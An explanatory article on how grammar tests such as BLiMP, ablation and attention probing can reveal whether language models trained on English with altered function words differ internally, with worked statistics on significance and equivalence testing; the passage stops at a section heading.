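# Same grammatical accuracy, different internal mechanisms: what attention probing and ablation can show about language models

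## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It learns to do this by repeatedly predicting the next word in a large body of text. Researchers often test a model on grammar by checking whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Two models with the same score on such a test might work the same way internally, or they might respond to different features of the sentence, use different parts, or carry out different steps.

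Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *From Linear Input to Hierarchical Structure*, argue that equal scores can hide such differences. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type (released by OpenAI in 2019) on versions of English with altered function words, which are short grammatical words such as "the", "of", "is" and "that". They concluded that models with similar grammar scores had "distinct internal mechanisms". The abstract of the conference version, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), makes the narrower claim that different training conditions lead to different reliance on function words. Reliance is not the same as mechanism, so it matters which claim the evidence supports.

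### How a model scores a sentence

GPT-2 reads from left to right. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the sentence. In practice researchers add logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

$$\log p(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

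A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. Yang and colleagues give this one, in lower case like all their training text:

- brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him .
- brian thought that rebecca was criticizing himself .

The second sentence is ungrammatical because "himself" has to refer to someone in its own clause, and the only candidate there is Rebecca. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration, with each word treated as one token.

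| | Six shared words | "him" or "himself" | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | −31.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −34.0 |
| Ungrammatical | −31.0 | −3.9 | −0.6 | −35.5 |

The six shared words add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the comparison. The remaining difference of 1.5 makes the grammatical sentence about 4.5 times as probable, so this imaginary model's answer counts as correct, as it would if the difference were only 0.01.

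*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) has become the standard collection of such pairs for English. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set isolates one grammatical contrast. The sets fall into 12 broader phenomena, including subject-verb agreement and binding (the phenomenon in the pair above). Scripts generated the sentences from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. Individual human judges agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and majority votes did so 96.4% of the time. The large version of GPT-2 reached 81.5%. A much cruder model, based only on the statistics of five-word sequences, reached 61.2%, so scoring somewhat above chance requires very little grammar.

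Comparing sentences in pairs helps separate grammar from meaning. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on both the message it conveys and whether it conveys that message grammatically. A likely message can outweigh an error. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "the moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "the moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The sentences in a good minimal pair convey nearly the same message, so a difference in their probabilities mainly reflects grammar. When Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without regard to pairing, probability separated them poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect separation, no measure they tried exceeded 0.75. The same models gave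 the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of the pairs.

Some of BLiMP's pairs meet this standard better than others. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had already conceded the implausibility but argued that it affects both sentences in a pair equally. That defence holds for comparisons within a pair, but it does less to answer the criticism about variety, because a model that does well on a thousand sentences from one template may have learned something that works only for sentences with that structure.

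A correct answer on the pair about Brian reveals little about how a model reached it. The model could treat "that" as the start of a new clause and look for the referent of "himself" inside that clause. It might instead check the gender of the nearest name, or choose "him" merely because it is a more common word than "himself". Warstadt and colleagues found a similar problem in sentences with question words. Every model they tested more or less succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a gap that the question word requires, but the models failed when it contained a gap that should not be there, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find". A model that had learned the general relation between question words and gaps should have succeeded in both cases. They conclude that one must look at several sets of pairs before attributing knowledge of a grammatical concept to a model.

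### Layers, heads and attention weights

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the sentence, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. The small GPT-2 in the central study has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all.

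A head works as follows. From the vector at each position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three matrices that the model learned during training. The dot product of a query with a key measures how well the two match. The head divides this product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, which keeps the scores from growing with that length. It then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

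$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The head's output $z_i$ is the sum of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers. The model applies one more learned transformation to $z_i$ and adds the result to the vector at position $i$. The restriction $j \le i$ means that a token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

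In the sentence about Brian, the model predicts the next word, "him" or "himself", from the position of "criticizing". Information from "that", "rebecca" or "brian" can affect this prediction only if it reaches that position, through one head or through a chain of heads in successive layers. Suppose one head at "criticizing" produces scaled scores of 2 for "that", 1 for "rebecca" and 0 for "was", with all other scores too low to matter. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the mixture comes from the position of "that". The weight does not show what the value vector at "that" contained, or whether any later layer used it.

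### Function words and their place in acquisition research

Linguists divide vocabulary into open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which regularly gain new members, and closed classes, which rarely do. Function words are closed-class words with a mainly grammatical role. For their training experiments, Yang and colleagues listed 116 in English: determiners ("the", "every"), prepositions, coordinating and subordinating conjunctions, and auxiliary verbs ("is", "would"). They left out pronouns because a pronoun is often the subject or object of a sentence, so altering it would remove a participant as well as a grammatical signal. Under this definition, "that" and "was" in the example are function words, but "him" and "himself" are not.

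Research on how children learn language gives these words a special role because they are very frequent, occur reliably with a particular type of phrase, and tend to stand at the edges of phrases, which could help a learner see where one phrase ends and the next begins. Getz and Newport, in *Biased statistical learning of closed-class items*, explain the link to phrase types by noting that a sentence with a determiner must also contain a noun, whereas a noun can occur with or without a determiner. A learner who tracks what "the" predicts will therefore find a pattern, but may find none by tracking what predicts "the". Infants seem to use familiar function words early on to pick out new words and sort them into grammatical categories. The Anchoring Hypothesis is the proposal that function words draw a learner's attention to the grammatically important places in a sentence.

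Getz and Newport also tested the asymmetry on adults, using an invented language in which words of class X never appeared without a word of class Y. Participants learned this rule better when X was one short, frequent word, "ka", than when X was a class of three longer words and Y was "ka". The first experiment had only 16 participants, eight in each condition. In a follow-up where "ka" was still frequent but no longer sounded distinctive, the advantage shrank but did not quite disappear.

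Much of the earlier evidence came from English or from artificial languages, so Yang and colleagues checked the three properties in 186 languages, using the Universal Dependencies collection of grammatically annotated texts. On frequency, they compared the share of the vocabulary that function words make up with their share of running text. Everywhere a small part of the vocabulary accounted for a disproportionately large part of the text. For the link to phrase types, they measured how varied the grammatical neighbours of each word class are:

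$$H(x) = -\sum_{t} p(t \mid x) \log_2 p(t \mid x)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that a word grammatically connected to a word of class $x$ belongs to class $t$. A low value means that words of class $x$ connect mostly to words from a few classes. The average was lower for function words than for content words in every language.

The result for phrase edges looks the most striking, but it needs the most careful reading. In the median language, 95% of function words stood at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58% of content words. The annotations do not mark phrases directly, so Yang and colleagues inferred them from links between individual words. They left out auxiliaries, which the inferred phrases misplace, and counted only adjectives and numerals as content words for this comparison. They also treated a function word as being at an edge if it was next to another function word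 at an edge, as "the" is in "in the garden". They acknowledge that these adjustments reflect assumptions drawn from English. The tendency is probably real, but the size of the gap depends partly on how they measured it.

### Three things "a different mechanism" can mean

A mechanism is the way a model gets from its input to its output. Two models' mechanisms can differ at three levels, and evidence of a difference at one level is not necessarily evidence of a difference at another.

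Models with the same accuracy may use different cues, that is, different features of the input. English verbs agree with their subjects, but in most sentences the subject is also the nearest preceding noun, so a learner could match the verb to either one. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, trained small transformers on artificial sentences in which all nouns were singular or all were plural, which made the two rules indistinguishable. They varied how predictable the subject was from the verb. On test sentences like those in training, every group of models scored at or near 100%. The models were then tested on sentences such as "by the protectors the trader by the teachers trades", where the other nouns differ in number from the subject. Models whose training data had paired verbs with many different subjects about equally often did badly, while models that had seen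 each verb mostly with a few subjects came close to 100%. The second test revealed a difference that the first had missed, without anyone looking inside a model. It does not show which wrong rule the failing models used, because it put nouns of the wrong number both before and after the subject. A model that failed may have followed the nearest noun or the first one.

Two models may also use different components. This kind of difference is the easiest to find and overrate. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If the same model is trained twice with only the seed changed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data), a function performed by head 1 of layer 3 in one run may be performed by head 7 in the other. Trott studied heads that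 attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. These heads appeared at much the same stage of training in every run, after roughly two billion tokens, but their location varied considerably more than their timing. A comparison by head number alone would have counted some of them as different mechanisms. Trott adds that an attention pattern alone does not establish a head's function.

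Finally, two models may carry out different algorithms, meaning different sequences of steps, even when they use the same cue. Suppose both make the verb agree with the true subject. One might store the subject's number as soon as it appears and carry it forward past every intervening noun, while the other might search back for the subject only when a verb is due. Their answers could be identical on every sentence. A model's components can also change while its algorithm stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed a circuit, a subset of a model's components that together perform a task, over the course of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Individual heads dropped out of the circuit and others took their place, but the overall procedure stayed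 the same.

Measured against these three levels, the evidence of Yang and colleagues concerns cues and components. They did not attempt to reconstruct an algorithm.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A model may contain information that it doesn't use to produce its answer. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier, a small separate program, to read from the vector at "criticizing" whether the word "that" occurred earlier in the sentence, and the classifier is nearly always right. The information is then present where the model makes its choice. But the model may choose "him" only because "him" is common, and would give the same answer without that information. Trained classifiers also make it hard to distinguish what the model had learned from what the classifier learned during its own training, a problem Warstadt and colleagues raise about an earlier grammar test.

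Finding out whether a model uses something requires ablation, which means interfering with that thing and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers may delete a word from the sentence, block attention to it or switch off an attention head. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction between how models "represent" function words and how they "deploy" them. They study the first by reading attention patterns and the second by removing function words at test time. If accuracy falls after the removal, the model relied on those words in some way, but two models whose accuracy falls by the same amount could still use different heads and different algorithms.

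## Test scores: models trained on altered versions of English

Yang and colleagues made several versions of the same English text that differed only in their function words, then trained the same type of network on each version. Systematic differences between the resulting models should therefore come from the function words, provided they are larger than the differences between two training runs on the same text.

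### Seven versions of one text

The text came from Wikipedia. Speech addressed to children would have suited a study of language acquisition better, but one of the alterations requires a parser (a program that works out which words depend on which), and parsers are less accurate on such speech. The training portion contains about 76 million words. For each version, Yang and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models from random weights, each with a different seed and ten passes through the text, for a total of 21 models. Each version also had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the alterations change the vocabulary. All versions had the same content words and total amount of data, and all except the one without function words had the same distribution of sentence lengths.

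The alterations target the three properties that are supposed to help a learner: frequency, the link to phrase types and position at phrase edges. This is what happens to the sentence about Brian in each version:

| Training condition | Label in the paper | Example | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | NaturalFunction | brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him . | None |
| No function words | NoFunction | brian thought rebecca criticizing him . | All three |
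| Five function words | FiveFunction | brian thought the rebecca will criticizing him . | None, but variety is lost |
| Enlarged inventory | MoreFunction | brian thought blat rebecca wam criticizing him . | High frequency |
| Set by the next word | BigramDep | brian thought albeit rebecca with criticizing him . | Link to phrase type |
| Shuffled | RandomDep | brian thought since rebecca until criticizing him . | Link to phrase type |
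| Moved off phrase boundaries | WithinBoundary | brian thought rebecca was that criticizing him . | Position at phrase edges |

In the version with five function words, a single word replaces all the function words in each grammatical category. Every auxiliary becomes "will", for example, and every determiner becomes "the". This makes each remaining function word extremely frequent. In principle it also preserves the link between function words and phrase types. In the example, however, "that" introduces a clause but has still become "the", apparently because "that" can also be a determiner. In this version's training text, "the" therefore appears before both nouns and some clauses, which somewhat weakens the link.

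Yang and colleagues also made the opposite change, enlarging the inventory by replacing each function word with ten invented ones of similar form, such as "blat" for "that" and "wam" for "was". The text contains as many function words as before, but they are spread over roughly 1,200 types, so each type is on average a tenth as frequent as the original.

The sentence "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" shows how the next two conditions differ. In one, the next word determines the function word, so "by" comes before both occurrences of "dog". In the shuffled version, "by" comes before the first "dog" and "at" before the second. Function words keep their places in both versions, but they no longer indicate what type of phrase is coming. When the next word determines the function word, however, "by" still narrows down which content word will follow, because GPT-2 processes "by"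 before "dog". A model can use this to predict text without learning anything about phrases.

The last alteration moves each function word directly beside the word it depends on. This changes the position of 55% of function words, and over 99% of the training sentences contain at least one that moves. The sentence about the dogs becomes "a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden". Yang and colleagues say this destroys the boundary cue, which seems too strong for this example. The words "a" and "another" have not moved, since they were already beside their nouns, and the final phrase still begins with function words, though in the wrong order. If accuracy falls only slightly in this condition, phrase edges may matter little to the model, or enough of them may remain intact. Yang and colleagues suggest that the alteration did limited damage because it follows a fixed rule, so the model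 can still learn a relation between function words and structure.

### A separate test for each version

Yang and colleagues used BLiMP rather than perplexity, the usual measure of a language model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts new text, which would be misleading because the versions of English differ in how predictable they are. No model can predict a randomly chosen function word well, so one trained on shuffled text would look worse even if it had learned just as much about everything else.

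Natural BLiMP sentences would have been unfamiliar to most of these models, so Yang and colleagues altered the test sentences in the same ways as the training text. The model trained without function words is tested on "brian thought rebecca criticizing him" and the same string ending in "himself". For the model with the enlarged inventory, both sentences contain "blat" and "wam".

Removing function words erases some of the contrasts that BLiMP tests. For example, "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" differ in whether the noun agrees with "that". Without function words they become "rachelle bought chair" and "rachelle bought chairs", which are both missing the word the noun has to agree with. Yang and colleagues therefore removed 13 of BLiMP's 67 sub-phenomena because a function word decides the answer in them. These were all eight sets on agreement between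 determiners and nouns, all four on quantifiers, and one on negative polarity items (words such as "ever" that need a negation or something similar nearby). That left 54 sub-phenomena from ten of the original twelve groups. If a pair's two sentences became identical in any condition, they removed that pair from all conditions.

All the models are tested on the same underlying pairs, but the sentences differ between conditions, which complicates comparisons. Suppose the model trained without function words does worse on the pair about Brian. It may have learned less about English clauses, but the question may also be harder, because the sentence now lacks "that" and "was", which helped to mark where Rebecca's clause begins. The test score combines both effects. This is probably unavoidable, since testing every model on natural English would penalise models for not knowing words they had never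 seen.

The filtering also removes the parts of grammar where function words matter most directly, so the remaining differences between conditions don't show, for example, how well a model learned to match "these" with a plural noun.

### What the models scored

In the revised version of the study, the models trained on natural English had the highest average accuracy and those trained without function words the lowest:

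| Training condition | Accuracy (%) | Difference from natural |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 72.7 | |
| Five function words | 70.9 | −1.8 |
| Enlarged inventory | 69.7 | −3.0 |
| Moved off phrase boundaries | 69.7 | −3.0 |
| Set by the next word | 67.4 | −5.3 |
| Shuffled | 67.0 | −5.7 |
| No function words | 60.7 | −12.0 |

Models trained on natural English score 22.7 points above chance, and those trained without function words score 10.7 points above it. Content words and their order alone are thus enough for nearly half of the advantage over guessing. Among the altered versions that keep function words, breaking the link between function words and phrase types lowers scores the most. It makes little difference whether the replacement words are chosen at random or determined by the next word.

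The two conditions that change frequency in opposite directions both score below natural English. Yang and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks effect", meaning that function words help most when they are frequent enough to be reliable and varied enough to distinguish one structure from another. The evidence that variety matters is weaker, because the models with five function words did not score significantly below natural English (p = 0.08). The models in all the other conditions did.

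For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a 5-gram model, which relies only on counts of five-word sequences, on each version. It scored 55.5% on natural English and lower than the transformer in every condition. It did better on the version whose function words are set by the next word than on natural English, presumably because each function word there narrows down the word that follows, a pattern the model can learn from its counts.

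Yang and colleagues take the gap between the two kinds of model as a sign that the transformers have some syntactic knowledge that simple sequence statistics cannot provide. The gap does rule out mere memorisation of short sequences, but it leaves other explanations open because a 5-gram model has two limitations. It uses only the four preceding words, and it learns nothing about a sequence missing from its training data, even if the data contain a very similar one. A neural network could outperform it by generalising over similar words while using the same four words of context.

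Some evidence suggests that the second handicap matters. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* compared 5-gram models with BabyBERTa, a small transformer, after training them on the same transcripts of speech to children. One 5-gram model counted words and the other counted parts of speech. One or the other beat the transformer on about a third of BLiMP's 67 sets. When they were credited with every pair that at least one of them got right, they beat it on 48 sets. This scoring is generous (two independent coin tosses would score 75%), and the paper does not present it as a fair contest. But the two models evidently made different mistakes, which suggests that many of their errors came from sparse counts or wrong part-of-speech labels rather than from the short window itself.

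The same paper shows that one can score well on BLiMP without any grammar. Its researchers wrote simple rules by hand for each set, based on the presence or position of particular words or endings. The rules solved 14 of the 67 sets perfectly and averaged 84.35%, which is higher than the score of any model in the central study and slightly higher than the 81.5% that Warstadt and colleagues measured for the large GPT-2. However, the researchers knew what each set was testing when they wrote the rules.

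Such rules work because of how the test sentences are built. In four of the six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject stands directly before the verb. In the other two, a distracting noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" gives the right answer throughout. In one set of Zorro, a benchmark similar to BLiMP with a simpler vocabulary, choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the" is enough. Nobody claims that neural networks follow these particular rules, but the score would look the same if they did.

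Rules of this last kind make the effects of altering function words harder to interpret. If a model trained on natural English has learned a shortcut that involves "the", shuffling the function words removes it, and accuracy falls without any loss of grammatical knowledge.

### How the claim about distinct mechanisms changed

The study exists in two versions with noticeably different results. The first dates from January 2026, and Yang and colleagues published the revised one, the conference version, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July. Average accuracy changed as follows in three of the conditions:

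| Training condition | First version (%) | Revised version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Moved off phrase boundaries | 65.7 | 69.7 |
| Enlarged inventory | 58.5 | 69.7 |

In the first version, moving function words off phrase boundaries lowered the score by only 1.6 points, a difference that was not significant in a paired t-test (p = 0.08). Yang and colleagues treated performance in the two conditions as comparable. Since the models also seemed to differ in how they attended to function words and how they performed without them, they concluded that similar results can arise from distinct internal mechanisms. They made this claim in the abstract and, in the discussion, presented it as a gap between performance and competence, a distinction linguists draw between what speakers do and what they know.

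In the revision, the scores for natural English and the version with displaced function words are no longer nearly tied. The difference grew to 3.0 points and became significant. The revision drops the claim about distinct mechanisms from the abstract, discussion and conclusion. The abstract keeps only the narrower claim about reliance, which doesn't require any two conditions to have equal scores.

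The score for the enlarged inventory changed even more, from 8.8 points behind natural English in the first version to 3.0 points behind in the revision. The first version's scores suggested that diluting the frequency of function words does far more harm than moving them, but in the revised scores both alterations are 3.0 points behind natural English. Anyone who cites the study for the relative importance of the three properties, or for the claim about mechanisms, should say which version they mean.

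Models with equal scores may still differ internally, but the two conditions that were supposed to demonstrate this no longer clearly match. The revised scores contain other close pairs, such as the enlarged inventory and the displaced function words at 69.7 each, or the two conditions at 67.4 and 67.0. However, none of the altered versions of English now clearly matches natural English.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

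Among the remaining conditions, the one with five function words comes closest to matching natural English. It scored 1.8 points lower (p = 0.08), but a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. The first version drew the same kind of inference about the displaced function words, and that inference was weak even before the scores changed.

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. A p-value of 0.08 means that this would happen 8% of the time. By convention, that is not rare enough to reject the assumption of no difference, but failing to reject the assumption does not confirm it. A small or noisy experiment will often give a non-significant result even when the true difference is large.

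The range of differences that the data leave open is more informative than the p-value. One can reconstruct it roughly. If the estimate of 1.8 points varies from experiment to experiment according to a normal distribution, p = 0.08 corresponds to an estimate 1.75 standard errors away from zero. One standard error is then about 1.03 points, and the 95% confidence interval is

$$1.8 \pm 1.96 \times 1.03 \approx 1.8 \pm 2.0$$

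or from about −0.2 to 3.8. Zero lies inside this interval, but so does 3.0, the loss that counted as significant in two other conditions. The data are as compatible with "five function words are about as bad as displaced ones" as they are with "five function words do no harm". The same calculation for the near-tie in the first version gives an upper limit of around 3.5 points. The revised difference of 3.0 lies below that limit, so the first result had never excluded a gap of this size.

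Showing that two conditions perform equally requires a different test, in which the burden of proof is reversed. The researcher first states a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and does so before seeing the results. An equivalence test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other and tries to reject both possibilities. At the usual 5% level this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. If each condition has $n$ training runs whose accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$, and the average accuracies differ by $d$, the condition is

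$$|d| + t_{0.95,\,2n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} < \Delta$$

where $t_{0.95,\,2n-2}$ is a number from statistical tables that is larger for small samples. With three runs per condition it is 2.13, and the requirement becomes $|d| + 1.74\,s < \Delta$.

For natural English and five function words, the observed difference $d$ is 1.8, which already rules out a margin of one point. A margin of two points would work only if the three accuracies in each condition had a standard deviation of at most about 0.1. A margin of three points would allow a standard deviation of up to 0.7, but three points is the whole measured effect of displacing function words, so it can hardly count as too small to matter. Yang and colleagues' tables give averages over the seeds but not the individual accuracies or their spread, so readers cannot carry out the test.

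The enlarged inventory and the displaced function words would be a better pair for this purpose. Their averages are equal, so a margin of one point would require a standard deviation below about 0.6. With ten runs per condition instead of three, that limit would rise to about 1.3.

More test sentences cannot replace more training runs. A model's accuracy on tens of thousands of pairs is a precise measurement of that model, but the claim concerns a training condition, and for each condition there are three models. The revised analysis may not take full account of this. It uses a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression that here allows each phenomenon and each seed to have its own baseline:

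$$\text{accuracy} \sim \text{condition} + (1 \mid \text{category:phenomenon}) + (1 \mid \text{seed})$$

The seed term is shared across conditions, so it can account for seed 42 giving good results everywhere, but not for a lucky run with seed 42 on shuffled text alone. If accuracy went into the regression separately for each phenomenon, as the formula suggests, one lucky run would count as many independent pieces of evidence. The true uncertainty would then be greater than the p-values indicate, including those below 0.05. This would matter little for the 12-point deficit of the models trained without function words, but more for differences of three points.

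### What an average can hide

Even a proper demonstration of equivalence would cover only average accuracy, and models can reach the same average by succeeding on different parts of grammar. Yang and colleagues found that altering function words affected some parts of grammar more than others. The effect was relatively small for negative polarity items, for instance, which a model may be able to learn from other cues.

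The clearest illustration comes from Warstadt and colleagues, who tested two very different networks on the full BLiMP. One was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. The other was Transformer-XL, which uses attention. Both had learned from roughly 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their overall scores differ by 0.2 points, but the scores for individual phenomena differ by much more:

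| Phenomenon | LSTM (%) | Transformer-XL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 67 sets | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Irregular verb forms | 89.1 | 78.2 |
| Question words and gaps | 73.9 | 66.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Quantifiers | 64.5 | 69.3 |
| Ellipsis | 67.6 | 77.2 |

These two networks cannot have the same mechanism at the level of components, because this LSTM has no attention heads. Networks can therefore get almost identical scores on BLiMP with different mechanisms. Their behaviour can still be similar. The accuracies of these two have a correlation of 0.9 across all 67 sets, so the sets that are hard for one are mostly hard for the other. Warstadt and colleagues think that similar training data may explain this.

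Similar scores on a single phenomenon can also hide differences between networks. On subject-verb agreement, the two networks are only about four points apart. Warstadt and colleagues compared simple sentences such as "the sisters bake" with sentences in which a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, such as "the sisters who met Cheryl bake". The intervening noun lowered the LSTM's score by 20 points and Transformer-XL's by only 5. The LSTM seems to give more weight to nearby nouns, so the two networks may use different cues. These results don't show that Transformer-XL identifies the subject by its grammatical role, because matching the verb to the first noun would also work in these sentences.

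Some of the difference between two profiles can come from the scoring method. The standard method compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so it includes words that come after the one that decides whether the sentence is grammatical. For Transformer-XL, these later words often reversed a correct preference. The network did considerably better on agreement and binding when Warstadt and colleagues compared probabilities only at the deciding word. Some of the apparent weakness in grammar in the table may therefore come from irrelevant words at the end of the sentence.

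The most detailed comparison would be between the models' answers on individual pairs, because models with the same accuracy can make different errors. Two models that each score 69.7% never disagree if they fail on the same pairs, disagree on about 42% of the pairs if their errors are independent, and disagree on about 61% if their errors never coincide. Two models trained on the same version of English with different seeds will also disagree on some pairs, so only disagreement beyond that baseline would point to an effect of the training condition.

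## Attention probing: finding heads that attend to function words

Test scores cannot show which parts of a model handle function words, so Yang and colleagues examined its attention weights. For each set of BLiMP sentences, they identified which of the 144 attention heads most often links words to function words. The model may have developed specialised parts for function words if the same few heads rank first on nearly every set, but it probably has not if the top head keeps changing. The researchers left out the models trained without function words.

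In attention probing, the researcher reads the attention weights that the model has already computed instead of training a classifier. This avoids the difficulty with trained classifiers, but the method has weaknesses of its own.

### The probe step by step

The numbers below are invented attention weights for a single head on the sentence "the dog was barking", assuming the tokenizer splits "barking" into "bark" and "ing". Each row shows one token's attention weights over itself and the tokens before it.

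| From | the | dog | was | bark | ing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | | | | |
| dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | |
| was | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | | |
| bark | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| ing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The first step merges tokens into words. Attention to a split word is the sum over its tokens, and attention from a split word is the average over its tokens. "Bark" and "ing" give "was" 0.40 and 0.20, so "barking" gives "was" 0.30. The weights in each row still add up to 1:

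| From | the | dog | was | barking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | | | |
| dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | | |
| was | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| barking | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The second step gives each pair of words a single link, whose strength is the larger of the two attention weights between them:

$$\ell_{ij} = \max(a_{ij},\, a_{ji})$$

In GPT-2, a word cannot attend to later words, so one of the two weights is always zero. The link between "the" and "dog" is therefore the 0.70 weight from "dog" to "the". This step matters most for the first word of a sentence, which can attend only to itself and would otherwise have no links.

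Each word's partner is then the other word to which it has the strongest link. For head $h$ in layer $l$,

$$f_{h,l}(x_i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i}\; \ell_{ij}^{(h,l)}$$

In the example, "the" and "dog" are each other's partners. The partner of "was" is "dog" (0.50), and the partner of "barking" is "was" (0.30).

The head's function attention score is the share of words whose partner belongs to the set $F$ of function words:

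$$S_F(h,l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[f_{h,l}(x_i) \in F\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, and the expression after the summation sign is 1 if a word's partner is a function word and 0 otherwise. Two of the four words, "dog" and "barking", have function words as partners, so this head scores 0.5.

Yang and colleagues calculated this score for all 144 heads on each BLiMP sub-phenomenon and kept the head with the highest score, the function head. The 54 sub-phenomena left after their filtering thus produce 54 winners. If $p_{h,l}$ is the share of sub-phenomena on which a given head wins, the entropy of the wins measures how widely they are spread:

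$$H = -\sum_{h,l} p_{h,l} \log_2 p_{h,l}$$

The entropy is 0 bits if one head wins every sub-phenomenon and 1 bit if two heads each win half of them. It reaches its maximum of $\log_2 54$, or about 5.75 bits, if every sub-phenomenon has a different winner. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of heads, which is how many heads would produce the same entropy if they shared the wins equally.

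Entropy has a clear advantage for comparing models because it does not depend on how the heads are numbered, so two training runs that put the same function in different places can still have the same value. However, it ignores the size of the gap between the highest-scoring head and the next. Suppose two heads score 0.62 and 0.61 on every sub-phenomenon. The first scores highest on all 54, so the entropy is 0, although the second links words to function words almost as often. If the order of the two heads instead flips on half the sub-phenomena, the entropy rises to 1 bit, although the model's attention has hardly changed. Yang and colleagues report how often the leading heads score highest but not the scores themselves, so readers can't tell how large the gaps are. Entropy therefore does not fully support their statement that a few heads account for most of the attention to function words.

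### From grammatical relations to word classes

The method goes back to Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?* BERT is a transformer that can attend to words on both sides of a position, and the version they studied has 144 heads. Using *Wall Street Journal* sentences with labeled grammatical relations, they checked how often the word that each word attends to most, in a given head, was the one grammatically related to it. No head did well across all relations. The best one identified the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word to the right. But some heads did very well on particular relations, such as the one between a determiner and its noun.

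In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) added the step of taking the larger of the two directions. They picked the best head for each grammatical relation and combined the results into one score to track the growth of grammatical attention during BERT's training. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted the probe to models that read from left to right, including GPT-2, to investigate why the fit between such models and human reading times peaks early in training and then declines.

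Aoyama and Wilcox point out that left-to-right reading creates an imbalance in attention weights. The tenth word in a text divides its attention among ten words, so each gets 0.1 on average. Later words divide theirs among many more, so with a context of 1,024 tokens, each gives the tenth word only about 0.002 on average. A word's links to earlier words therefore tend to be stronger than its links to later ones. Aoyama and Wilcox got similar results when they rescaled the weights, so they kept the original ones. The imbalance is much smaller in BLiMP's short sentences, but it runs in the same direction. It may matter more for function words than for grammatical relations in general, because English function words so often come just before the content words they belong with.

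Yang and colleagues changed the scoring more fundamentally. In the earlier studies, a head scored a point only if it picked out the grammatically correct word, but in theirs any function word counts. In "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him", linking "him" to "that" counts as much as linking "criticizing" to "was", although "him" and "that" have no direct grammatical relation. They describe the probe as predicting each word's syntactic parent, the word it depends on. But in the annotation scheme they use, "the" depends on "dog" and not the other way round, so a function word will rarely be the correct parent. The score therefore measures attention to function words, and a head could score highly without following any grammatical relation.

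### Concentrated heads, but not in every run

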